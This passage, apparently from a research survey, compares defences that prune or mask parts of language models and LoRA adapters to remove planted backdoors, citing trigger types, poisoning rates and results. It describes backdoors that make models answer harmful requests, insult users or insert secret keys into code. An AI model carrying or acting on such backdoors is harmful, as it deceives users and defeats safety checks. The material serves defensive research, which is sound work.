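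The two successful scored cuts also relied on the trigger to set the number of channels pruned. Fu and Gao increased this number until ASR on triggered inputs reached zero, which took four channels ranked by activation or two ranked by trigger sensitivity. A defender without the trigger wouldn't know where to stop. On a separate set of 1,000 triggered inputs, the cuts left ASRs of 0.1% and 0% respectively, so the result wasn't specific to the 240 inputs used to choose the number.

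Removing two channels at random from each module lowered ASR from 60.4% to 5.4%, much lower than removing one channel chosen by either score. The number of channels removed therefore mattered more than which ones were chosen. The random cut and the trigger-sensitivity cut also removed almost the same amount of B, so a difference in the amount removed can't explain why their results were so close.

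This result especially weakens the case for the activation score. Pruning by that score reached zero only after four channels were removed, by which point half of the adapter was gone. These figures don't show that choosing channels by activation score works better than choosing them at random.

Removing channels at random would work if the backdoor fires only when the adapter pushes strongly enough towards the planted answer. Removing two of eight channels weakens that push by roughly a quarter in an average module. If many of the 20 endings only just set off the backdoor, that reduction is enough to keep them from setting it off.

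The remaining 5.4% is 13 successes in 240 attempts. One of the 20 endings is the exact phrase used in training, and it appears in 12 of the 240 inputs. The attacker's own trigger could therefore still work every time after the random cut, even though the looser variants almost never do. Fu and Gao's undefended adapter for the three-billion-parameter Qwen model had this pattern, with an ASR of 100% on the exact training trigger and 5.4% over the 20 endings.

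If the same thing happened here, a backdoor at 5.4% still works for its owner and one at 0% doesn't, so trigger sensitivity would deserve credit for the difference. Breaking down the random result by ending would settle the question. Repeating the random cuts would too, since a single cut could be unusually lucky or unlucky, and Fu and Gao don't state how many they made.

The sizes in the table also show that magnitude would have been a poor guide, because the channels that reacted most to the trigger were neither larger nor smaller than the rest. An eighth of the channels would hold 12.5% of B's squared size if they were average. The channels with the highest trigger sensitivity held 12.5%, and those with the lowest activation held 12.2%. Fu and Gao also weighted both scores by column length, which corrects for stretched channels. The weighted scores needed the same numbers of cuts, four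 and two, so stretching doesn't seem to have been the problem in this adapter.

Clean utility is harder to judge. Every pruned adapter in the table had higher perplexity on the reference answers than the model with B set to zero, which disables the adapter. By this measure alone, removing the adapter would be better than pruning it.

Perplexity doesn't measure everything an adapter is trained to do. Fu and Gao repeated the scored cuts on the adapter trained to begin its answers with a fixed heading. Before pruning, its ASR was 25% and all 50 test answers had the heading. Cutting four channels by activation removed the backdoor and kept the heading in 94% of answers. Cutting two by trigger sensitivity kept the heading in 98% but left an ASR of 4.6%. Zeroing B, the trivial defence, removed the heading every time. Channel pruning can therefore keep a simple skill that zeroing B destroys.

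### Pruning single weights in larger models

Two other studies pruned single weights in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and neither removed the backdoors. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Wanda as a baseline for their own defence. They trained rank-32 adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and poisoned 5% of the data. The planted behaviour was a jailbreak, in which the model answers harmful requests it would normally refuse. They used five attacks, with triggers including an odd word, a topic phrase and a statement of the year.

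They applied Wanda to the linear layers of the base model and adapter together and removed 30% of the weights. Their tables label this baseline "Fine-Pruning", but it involved no fine-tuning. The averages over the five attacks were:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after Wanda | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 80.2% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 75.0% | 70.6% | 68.7% |
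| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 75.8% | 59.7% | 59.1% |

On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) rose for all five attacks. Average ASR fell only on Mistral-7B, by 2.4 percentage points. When Huo and colleagues switched the task on Llama-3-8B to multiple-choice commonsense questions, average ASR again rose slightly, from 73.5% to 75.0%.

This outcome is expected, because Wanda was designed to choose cuts that disturb the model's outputs as little as possible. The 30% cut left mathematical accuracy almost unchanged, and the planted behaviour also survived. Wanda scored the combined weights, and an adapter usually changes each weight by only a small fraction of its original size, so the base model's values largely determined the ranking and the adapter had little influence on which weights were removed.

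The rise in ASR may come from damage to the base model. That model could already refuse harmful requests before the adapter was added, and this backdoor switches refusal off. Removing 30% of the weights could weaken refusal a little further. Huo and colleagues don't report how often the pruned models refused harmful requests without a trigger, so this is a guess. The changes are also small. The percentages match a test of 99 prompts, on which 3.4 points is three or four extra successes per attack.

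Pruning the base model also breaks a condition of the defender's task, which is to clean the adapter without changing the base model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to that task. They zeroed the half of the adapter's weights with the smallest absolute values, which amounted to about 0.15% of all the parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. The adapters were trained on 20,000 clean instructions and 200 poisoned ones, again with a jailbreak as the planted behaviour.

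| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after pruning | ASR without trigger, before | ASR without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 74.7% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 91.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 70.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

On a test of 99 harmful prompts, pruning stopped nine, one and seven of the attacks that had succeeded without it. General helpfulness, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10, changed by no more than 0.3 points. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

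Magnitude pruning at 50% is a light edit because it removes only the smallest weights, which contribute little to the adapter's total size. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smallest half holds only about 7% of the sum of squares. By comparison, Fu and Gao's cut of two channels in eight removed about 25% of the squared size of B. The failure of magnitude pruning at 50% shows that the backdoor didn't depend on the small weights, but it doesn't show that deeper cuts to an adapter would fail at this scale.

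Here the base model was intact, and ASR fell for all three triggers. The model also answered a smaller share of harmful requests when no trigger was present. The drop in ASR fits the idea that damage to the base model raised ASR in Huo and colleagues' work. Weakening only the adapter seems to let some of the base model's refusals return.

Two other defences lowered ASR more than pruning did for every trigger, so these backdoors weren't unusually hard to remove. Fine-tuning the same models on examples of refusal, without any pruning, brought ASR to 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%, in the order of the table. Iwahana and colleagues' own defence, which plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, brought ASR to between 1.0% and 7.1%, but it needs more training and prior knowledge of the kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

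### Pruning attention heads

Attention heads have fixed boundaries, so it is at least clear which part of the model a head's score applies to. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways to choose which heads to remove. They used BERT, a 2018 Google transformer far smaller than current chat models. They pruned the model itself rather than an adapter, so removing a head removed original weights. The task was SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

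The triggers were hard to spot. One attack rewrote sentences to follow a rare grammatical pattern, with a subordinate clause at the front. The other rewrote them in the style of the Bible or of poetry. After either attack, the poisoned model tended to label rewritten negative sentences as positive.

The defender in this study had no trigger and no clean reference model, but did have 60,570 clean training examples, which is far more than the few inputs available to someone who downloads an adapter. For the gradient-based version, the steps were:

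1. Fine-tune the poisoned model on the clean examples.
2. Score each head by the gradient of the loss with respect to its key projection, using the formula given earlier.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring heads in small groups, and check accuracy on 872 validation sentences after each group.
4. When accuracy falls below 85%, restore the most important heads from the last group and stop.
5. Load the original poisoned model again, remove the chosen heads, and fine-tune it on the clean examples.

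The other five strategies chose heads differently. Layer-wise pruning removed the heads with the lowest variance, from 20% of heads in the early layers up to 80% in the deepest. Another strategy was gradient pruning with added penalties on large weights. Randomised pruning removed random heads to create several models, then combined them. The reinforcement-learning version usually removed the head with the lowest variance but sometimes removed a random one. Bayesian pruning removed the heads whose outputs varied least when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

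Chapagain and colleagues report the label flip rate, the share of negative sentences that the model wrongly calls positive. Lower is better.

| Method | Flip rate, grammatical trigger | Flip rate, style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% ± 4.0 | 35.4% ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% ± 3.9 | 28.2% ± 3.8 |
| Gradient pruning | 31.7% ± 0.9 | 30.3% ± 1.4 |
| Gradient pruning with weight penalties | 33.6% ± 1.9 | 31.6% ± 2.9 |
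| Layer-wise pruning | 37.4% ± 0.8 | 33.0% ± 2.4 |
| Randomised pruning | 37.5% ± 2.5 | 32.3% ± 4.3 |
| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 35.5% ± 2.0 | 28.1% ± 1.5 |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.4% ± 1.4 | 29.5% ± 1.3 |

Every pruning method had a lower flip rate than ordinary fine-tuning, and clean accuracy stayed between 91.0% and 92.8%. Chapagain and colleagues conclude that gradient pruning works best against the grammatical trigger, and that reinforcement learning and Bayesian pruning work better against the style trigger.

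A baseline that prunes nothing and only raises the learning rate during clean fine-tuning weakens that conclusion. It came within 1.7 percentage points of the best pruning method on the first trigger and 0.1 on the second, and both gaps are well inside its own spread of nearly four points. Some of the scores also did no better than randomised pruning. On the grammatical trigger, layer-wise and Bayesian pruning were within 0.2 points of it, although gradient pruning beat it by 5.8. On the style trigger, reinforcement-learning pruning beat it by the most, 4.2 points.

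The flip rates are still high after pruning, at 28% or more. Some of these flips would happen without the backdoor. A model with 92% accuracy mislabels about 8% of unmodified sentences, and rewriting a sentence as biblical prose may obscure whether the reviewer liked the film. The study doesn't include a clean model's flip rate on the same rewritten sentences, so we can't tell how much of the 28% a defence could remove.

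Layer-wise pruning removed up to 80% of the heads in the deepest layers, but the flip rate for the grammatical trigger was still 37.4%. Either the backdoor depended on the surviving heads or much of it was outside attention. Head pruning leaves every MLP untouched, and Li and Kim's deletion tests suggest that the MLPs can keep a backdoor working on their own. Those tests used a much larger model, so the second explanation is plausible but unproven for BERT.

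### Pruning adapters to restore safety

Scored pruning has had clearer success with a related problem. Fine-tuning can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to repair this by removing whole layers of the adapter.

Their score measures how far a layer's update departs from the changes that safety training made. For each layer they subtract the weights of the plain pretrained model from those of its chat version, for example Llama-2-7B from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They call the difference M and use it to build a projection matrix:

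P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

P keeps the part of an update that lies in the column space of M and discards the rest. If ΔW is the adapter's update for the layer, the discarded part has size

d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖

A large d means much of the update lies outside the directions associated with safety training. Ao and colleagues subtract the average distance over all layers from each layer's d, rescale the result by the spread of the distances, and remove the ten layers with the highest scores. If the same average and spread apply to every layer, this gives the same ranking as d alone. The method needs no training or data.

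The formula cannot rank layers when M is square and invertible, because P is then the identity matrix, PΔW equals ΔW, and d is zero for every layer. The difference between two fully trained weight matrices is usually invertible. The experiments did produce a ranking, so their calculation probably used some approximation to P, and it is hard to say exactly what the score measured.

The results are still good. Ao and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for the attention matrices on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. They define "attack success rate" as the share of harmful requests that the model answers without using any of a list of refusal phrases.

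| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After pruning ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.2% | 25.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2% | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 23.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.3% | 70.5% | 25.6% |

Pruning barely changed how well models with the adapters summarised text. On Llama-2, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, was 31.0 before pruning and 30.9 after, compared with 21.9 without an adapter. Pruning also worked on an adapter trained only on ordinary instructions, with no harmful data, reducing the share of harmful requests the model answered from 25.2% to 4.6%.

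An adapter can lose ten layers and still work, at least for summarising, which is useful to know when trying to remove a backdoor. It is less clear how much the choice of layers mattered. Ao and colleagues compared their score with an earlier version of the same measure, and the two gave almost identical results on Llama-2, at 6.9% and 7.0%. They didn't test removing ten layers at random, although a random comparison was very informative in Fu and Gao's work.

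The study doesn't test a backdoor. The harmful behaviour in these adapters needs no trigger, so anyone can find it by asking a few harmful questions, and can check whether pruning has worked by asking them again. Ao and colleagues used such a check to compare removing 5, 10, 15 and 20 layers, and chose ten because it gave the best balance of safety and skill. A defender facing a hidden trigger couldn't tell this way whether pruning had worked, because the model would refuse every test question both before and after it.

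The type of backdoor also matters. A jailbreak backdoor has to overcome the model's refusals, so its update might stand out when compared with the changes made by safety training. Lelle's backdoor makes a security filter classify an attack as benign, which has no obvious connection with refusal, so distance from the safety directions gives no particular reason to cut the layers that hold it.

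## Learning which parts to remove when the trigger is unknown

Pruning by score rates each unit separately and leaves the defender to decide how many to cut. A learned mask handles both steps by optimisation. The defender attaches an adjustable number to every unit, and training sets all the numbers together. For a low-rank adapter, the numbers go between the two matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) B diag(m) A

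The mask m has r entries between 0 and 1, and diag(m) is the r × r matrix with those entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Channel i now contributes mᵢbᵢaᵢ, so mᵢ = 1 keeps the channel and mᵢ = 0 removes it. W, B and A stay fixed. Fu and Gao's adapter for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would need 1,344 mask entries, one per channel.

Most of the published evidence on masking rank channels is indirect because it comes from other settings. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) trains masks on image classifiers, and Li and Kim prune adapters by MLP neuron rather than by rank channel.

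### Training the mask

A defender can choose m by minimising a sum of three terms:

L_clean(m) + β L_suspect(m) + λ Σ(1 − mᵢ)

L_clean is the model's error on the calibration set. L_suspect is high when the model shows the suspected behaviour. The last term adds λ to the loss for every channel removed, which discourages the optimiser from emptying the adapter. The defender sets β and λ. If the defender knew the trigger, L_suspect could be the error on triggered prompts paired with ordinary answers. When the trigger is unknown, the defender needs another way to measure the suspected behaviour.

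An on/off mask over 1,344 channels has about 10⁴⁰⁴ possible settings, too many to try. Gradient descent can't search them directly either, because it works by small steps and there is nothing between 0 and 1 to step to. The usual solution is to relax the mask, which means letting each entry take any value in between:

mᵢ = σ(k(cᵢ − 0.5)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts cᵢ, and the constant k controls how sharply the mask value mᵢ switches between 0 and 1. With k = 10, mᵢ is 0.05 when cᵢ is 0.2, 0.5 when cᵢ is 0.5, and 0.95 when cᵢ is 0.8.

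The gradient has a simple form. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the module's output, then for one token

∂L/∂mᵢ = (α/r)(g · bᵢ)(aᵢx)

The factor aᵢx measures how strongly the channel responds, and g · bᵢ measures whether its output raises or lowers the loss. When their product is positive, the channel raises the loss and gradient descent lowers its mask. An activation score uses only the size of aᵢx, so it does not measure how the response affects the answer.

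After training, the defender rounds each mask entry to 0 or 1, usually at a threshold of 0.5. Rounding can undo the defence. Suppose all eight channels of a module end at 0.6 and the backdoor needs 70% of the module's full push to work. The relaxed mask stops the backdoor, but rounding sets every entry to 1 and brings it back. Raising k during training drives the entries towards 0 or 1, though too large a k leaves almost no gradient for entries near those values. An adapter doesn't strictly need rounding, because the defender can multiply each column bᵢ by mᵢ and save the result as an ordinary adapter.

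Optimisation doesn't solve the rotation problem. In the earlier two-channel example, the rotated adapter with a mask (m₁, m₂) is

½m₁(p + q)(t + u) + ½m₂(q − p)(u − t)

The trigger alone now produces the planted output p at strength ½(m₁ + m₂). A task input alone produces the task output q at the same strength, so no mask can weaken one more than the other. Replacing diag(m) with a full r × r matrix would solve this, since that matrix could undo the rotation before removing anything. But at rank 8 it has 64 adjustable numbers per module instead of eight, and the defender would have to fit them with the same few examples.

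### Why clean data can't identify the backdoor

Suppose the defender has only clean examples and sets β to zero. A mask of all ones has no removal penalty, and its clean loss is already low because the attacker also trained on ordinary examples. Removing a channel adds a penalty of λ and will usually raise the clean loss too. The mask therefore stays at or near all ones, which leaves the poisoned adapter intact or nearly so.

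Penalising the channels kept, instead of those removed, would make the optimiser drop any channels not needed for the clean examples. That removes the backdoor only if the backdoor has channels of its own, which is also the assumption behind activation pruning. No choice of penalty changes the fact that two masks with the same outputs on the calibration set have the same clean loss, however differently they behave when the trigger appears.

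Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data has this weakness too, even though it can change every number in A and B. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) planted six backdoors in each of two four-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and fine-tuned each poisoned adapter on 100 clean examples. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 92% or higher for eight of the twelve backdoors. For the other four, which all made the model insult the user, it fell to between 0% and 22.5%. Clean training can evidently weaken or remove some backdoors, but the defender can't tell which.

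### Searching for the most damaging change

Adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021 for image classifiers, replaces the trigger with a worst-case disturbance of the network itself. Applied to a mask, and leaving out one detail, the problem is to choose m to minimise

γL(m) + (1 − γ) max L(m + δ), where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

L is the loss on clean data, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The inner step looks for the small changes δ that do the most damage, and the outer step adjusts m to minimize that damage. Training alternates between the two steps, after which the method removes the units with the lowest mask values.

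The idea is based on Wu and Wang's observation that when they disturbed a backdoored classifier's neurons in this way, it tended to assign clean images to the attacker's chosen class, as if the trigger were there. The neurons behind the backdoor were therefore unusually sensitive, and lowering their masks made the network more stable.

The method has a blind spot when applied to adapters. For small ε, the inner maximum is roughly

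L(m) + ε Σ|∂L/∂mᵢ|

and each of those gradients contains the factor aᵢx. If a channel is silent on clean text, aᵢx is zero, so disturbing its mask changes nothing and the search misses it. The omitted detail is that Wu and Wang also disturb the neurons' biases, constants added to their outputs, which can switch on a silent neuron. A standard adapter has no biases.

The search can also fail in more ways on text. When disturbed, a classifier with ten classes can give only nine wrong answers, and a backdoor makes one of them easy to reach. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, so the most damaging disturbance may produce only nonsense and reveal little about the planted answer.

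Even on images, the method needs a fair amount of clean data. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, the method left a median attack success rate of 51.4% when the defender had two clean images per class, 25.2% with ten and 16.7% with 100.

### Synthesising a trigger

Dunnett and colleagues construct a substitute trigger. Their method jointly trains a mask to remove the backdoor while preserving task performance, and the mask's inverse to do the opposite. The inverse produces a model in which the backdoor stands out, and the defender uses that model to guide the search for a trigger.

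A simple complement, which keeps exactly what the mask removes, would split the network into two halves that share nothing. Neither would work well, since both behaviours need many of the same units. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a selection step. Each unit has a second trainable number s, and with c now standing for the sigmoid value of the unit's mask variable, the two masks are

mask = c + s(1 − c)
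inverse = (1 − c) + sc

| Type of unit | s | c | Mask | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both behaviours | 1 | any | 1 | 1 |
| Needed for the task | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needed for the backdoor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only units with s near 0 can be pruned. A penalty on the sum of s is supposed to prevent excessive pruning, but as published it would encourage pruning by pushing s towards 0. The penalty may have been meant for 1 − s.

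Training compares the class probabilities, q and q′, from two versions of the classifier. Their dot product is the chance that labels drawn from each would match. The agreement loss is −log(q · q′), and the disagreement loss is −log(1 − q · q′). A warm-up on clean images first trains the masks so that the masked model agrees with the original and the inverse-masked model disagrees with it.

Optimizing the inner objective then produces the triggers. For each clean image, this means finding a pixel change that switches the original model to a different label and makes the inverse-masked model give that same label. The inverse mask has removed units that the clean task needs, so a change that works on both models is likely to use the backdoor.

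The outer objective updates c and s so that the masked model gives the altered image its original label. It also still requires the masked model to classify clean images correctly and the inverse to fail on them.

Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on 288 combinations of eight attacks, four convolutional networks, three poisoning rates and three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects, 10 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The table gives medians with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. "Recovery shortfall" is how far the repaired model falls short of labelling triggered images correctly. FT-SAM is a defence that fine-tunes the network without pruning it.

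| Method | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy lost (%) | Recovery shortfall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 66.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 65.8 / 58.5 / 56.9 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0 | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5 |

Invertible masks removed the backdoor far more reliably than adversarial neuron pruning and needed very little data. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss of clean accuracy marginal, but that understates a median of 17.3% with two images per class. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better than the masks on all three measures. The masks' advantage is clearest when clean data is scarce, as it usually is for someone who downloads an adapter.

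In most tests, the synthesised triggers resembled the real one in sending images to the attacker's class more often than chance would. ASR ended lower when they did so more often. A defender can't check this, though, without knowing which class the attacker chose.

Dunnett and colleagues also ran a small trial on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, masking coordinates of the vectors inside each block. With two clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 2.2% for one attack and 0% for another, but 67.4% for a third whose trigger varies from image to image, and more data didn't help with that one. This kind of mask can therefore work in transformers, but the trial covered only one dataset and is little evidence about text or adapters.

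Language models are harder to defend than image models because a defender can't alter a word slightly, as they can a pixel. They can instead alter the vectors inside the model. BEEAR, a 2024 defence by Zeng and colleagues, searches for a change to one layer's vectors that draws out the unwanted behaviour, then fine-tunes the model, without a mask, to behave safely despite that change.

Iwahana and colleagues tried BEEAR on the same three jailbreak backdoors as in their pruning test. For the random-string trigger, ASR fell from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. For the Shakespearean trigger, ASR fell only from 92.9% to 58.6%. BEEAR's users also have to know what the unwanted behaviour looks like, since the search aims for replies beginning with "Sure". Repairs based on an artificial trigger can thus miss the real backdoor or make the model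 less helpful.

### Planting decoy backdoors

A defender can avoid searching for the trigger by planting decoys, which are new backdoors with known triggers, in copies of the suspicious model and observing which parts change. If different backdoors rely on the same parts, those parts are likely to hold the unknown backdoor too.

Li and Kim build their method on this assumption. They train six pairs of models, all starting from the suspicious one. Both members of a pair train on the same 500 clean instructions, and one of them also trains on 500 poisoned examples with its own trigger and planted reply. Subtracting the clean twin from the poisoned one gives

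Δᵢ = θᵢ(poisoned) − θᵢ(clean)

where θ stands for the trained weights. Both twins start with the attacker's backdoor and see the same clean data, so the subtraction should cancel most of what they have in common and leave the effect of planting the decoy. The defender needs no clean reference model, but has to run twelve extra rounds of fine-tuning.

The score for component j adds the average size of its change to a measure of how consistent the change is:

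sⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + w · 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₗⱼ))

N is the number of pairs, and the second sum runs over every combination of two pairs i and l. The cosine in that sum is 1 when two decoys change the component in the same direction, and opposing changes count as zero. Li and Kim set w to 0.01.

The components are MLP neurons. A neuron's weights are one row of the gate projection, one row of the up projection and one column of the down projection. When the defender can edit only the adapter, removing neuron j means zeroing row j of B in the gate and up modules and column j of A in the down module. This removes the adapter's changes to the neuron but leaves the base model's weights intact.

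Pruning rows of B avoids the rotation problem because zeroing a row of B zeroes the same row of BA, however the attacker factored the adapter into B and A.

Li and Kim zeroed the adapter's changes to the top-scoring 35% of neurons in each layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and 40% in the 13-billion-parameter version. They then fine-tuned the adapter for five passes over 200 clean examples. As a baseline, they cut neurons at random and then fine-tuned. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over five attacks that use different triggers.

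| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Random cut and fine-tuning | Decoy-guided cut and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, insults | 28.2% | 10.2% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| 13B, insults | 52.4% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 52.3% | 65.4% | 10.8% |
| 13B, refusals | 87.7% | 69.9% | 82.8% | 12.9% |

(Two of the printed averages don't match the results for the individual attacks, so the table uses the latter.)

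The best evidence for the score comes from the refusal backdoors, which make the model turn down harmless requests. Random cuts didn't help there and left ASR higher than fine-tuning alone did. The decoy-guided cut removed most of the backdoor, so the score must have found neurons that matter. The insult results are weaker evidence because fine-tuning and random cuts already produced much of the drop in ASR. Two of the five insult attacks had also succeeded less than 7% of the time before any defence.

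The method worked on other models too. On Mistral-7B, where it also had to suppress attention heads, the average success rate of the insult attacks fell from 57.8% to 5.6%. On two versions of CodeLLaMA, Meta's programming model, the success rate of a backdoor that inserted a malicious line of code fell from 67.4% to 3.4% on one and from 76.3% to 6.1% on the other.

Clean utility remained high. After the defence, the poisoned 7B model averaged 66.5% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for a clean model. On MT-Bench, which scores open conversation out of 10, it reached 5.56, much better than the undefended poisoned model's 3.52 but below the clean model's 6.27.

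Most of the score's effect on ASR comes from measuring the size of each neuron's change. On a refusal backdoor, ranking neurons only by size left an ASR of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score and 77.0% for ranking only by consistency. Adding the consistency term slightly improved accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 58.9% to 59.4%. Using several decoys still helps because averaging over them makes the size estimate more reliable. ASR was 40.9% with one pair and 10.7% with six.

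The main weakness is that decoys have to resemble the attack. Li and Kim tested the neurons they had found with insult decoys against other backdoors in the 7B model, this time resetting the neurons completely instead of editing only an adapter. This left ASR at 5% or less for four other kinds of insult attack, but at 84.3% for a refusal backdoor, compared with 7.5% when the decoys matched the task.

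That result qualifies the claim that the defender needs no prior knowledge. In Li and Kim's illustration, the attacker's trigger produces "You are stupid!" and the decoys produce the very similar "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!". The defender can work without knowing the trigger but needs a good idea of what it makes the model do. The defender also has to choose what proportion of neurons to cut, and Li and Kim say the best choice varies by model and task.

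### A retest on newer models

Kim and colleagues tested the decoy method as a baseline for their own defence, NEEDLE, which requires the trigger and removes a direction from the weights. They adapted Li and Kim's released code, kept the six pairs and the 35% cut, and applied the method to the twelve backdoors described earlier. The triggers were "BadMagic", inserted into the prompt, and a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt. Before any defence, each backdoor worked at least 97.5% of the time.

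| Planted behaviour and trigger | Gemma, fine-tuning only | Gemma, decoy method | Qwen, fine-tuning only | Qwen, decoy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 22.5% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Insult, year | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 100% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 54.5% |
| Refusal, year | 100% | 71.5% | 99.5% | 3.0% |
| Secret key in code, "BadMagic" | 98.0% | 29.5% | 98.5% | 74.0% |
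| Secret key in code, year | 95.0% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 33.0% |
| Mean | 69.3% | 37.6% | 65.4% | 27.8% |

The decoy method nearly always beat fine-tuning alone, sometimes by a wide margin. But it was unreliable, with a standard deviation across the six attacks of about 35 percentage points on Gemma and 29 on Qwen. On Qwen, it almost eliminated the refusal backdoor with one trigger but left it working more than half the time with the other. Part of its improvement over fine-tuning may come from extra data, because its repair step used 200 clean examples and the fine-tuning baseline used 100.

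The choice of decoys could explain much of the gap between the two studies. Kim and colleagues gave their decoys different triggers and replies from the attacks. If those replies were also different in kind, we would expect poor results based on Li and Kim's transfer test. The failures fit this explanation, since the insults disappeared while refusals and secret keys often survived. But fine-tuning alone shows the same pattern, so insults may simply be easier to remove.

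The size and location of the cut may matter too. Li and Kim chose 35% for LLaMA-2-7B, raised it for the larger model and added attention heads for Mistral. Kim and colleagues applied the 35% setting to two new model families, Gemma and Qwen, and cut only MLP neurons. If either family relies on attention as Mistral seems to, this cut would leave much of the backdoor in place. Pruning more neurons and a few heads would test this explanation.

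The backdoors also differed. For the refusal attacks, Kim and colleagues added harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with the model's normal safe refusals, so that only harmless requests would produce the planted refusal. For the code attacks, they poisoned 40% of the training examples and used the rest to teach the model to insert the key only when it saw both the trigger and a request for code. Such training may produce a more precise backdoor that is harder to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Kim removed refusal backdoors that had worked almost every time.

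The retest is more relevant to an adapter's user than the original averages, because someone facing an unknown backdoor would also have to use default settings and guess at the decoys. The method preserved general ability, with benchmark scores rising slightly on both models. However, it changed the models' word-by-word predictions on ordinary prompts more than any of the other four defences tested.

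### Using decoys without pruning

Several other methods plant a decoy backdoor and then train it away, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. These methods don't require choosing which parts to cut. Iwahana and colleagues first use 200 examples to teach the model to answer harmful requests when a known "dummy" trigger is present. They then train it to refuse the same kind of request when that trigger is present. Across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and three kinds of unknown trigger, ASR fell from 55–93% to 0–7%.

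They justify this by comparing what the triggers do inside the model. They averaged the change each trigger makes to a layer's activations, then measured the cosine similarity between the average changes for pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two odd words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different kinds.

Some of that similarity could arise just because both backdoors lead to similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues also produced harmful answers without a backdoor, using a string of text optimised to break the model's safeguards. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the optimised string. This suggests that the backdoors share some internal mechanisms, though 16 prompts is a small sample.

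As with Li and Kim's decoys, the dummy backdoor has to produce the same kind of behaviour as the unknown one. Using a dummy backdoor that produced insults barely reduced the success of an unknown jailbreak backdoor. When both backdoors produced insults, the method worked, but the Mistral model's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.0.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Locphylax*, a method with a similar design. It plants backdoors with known triggers in a compromised model, and the researchers find that this draws the old and new backdoors together in the model's internal representations. Further fine-tuning then restores normal answers. The method doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's trigger, and they report an average ASR of 4.41% and a change in clean accuracy of no more than 0.5%.

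In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether removing one backdoor removes others. They used six models from three families, each with up to eight backdoors. Some backdoors switched the output to French or German, others changed its tone or capitalisation, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the other backdoors.

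On Llama-3.1-8B, training away the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also removed the French one. But removing other kinds of backdoor hardly weakened the two fixed-sentence backdoors, and removing one of those two didn't reliably remove the other. Continued training on clean text alone left the backdoors working.

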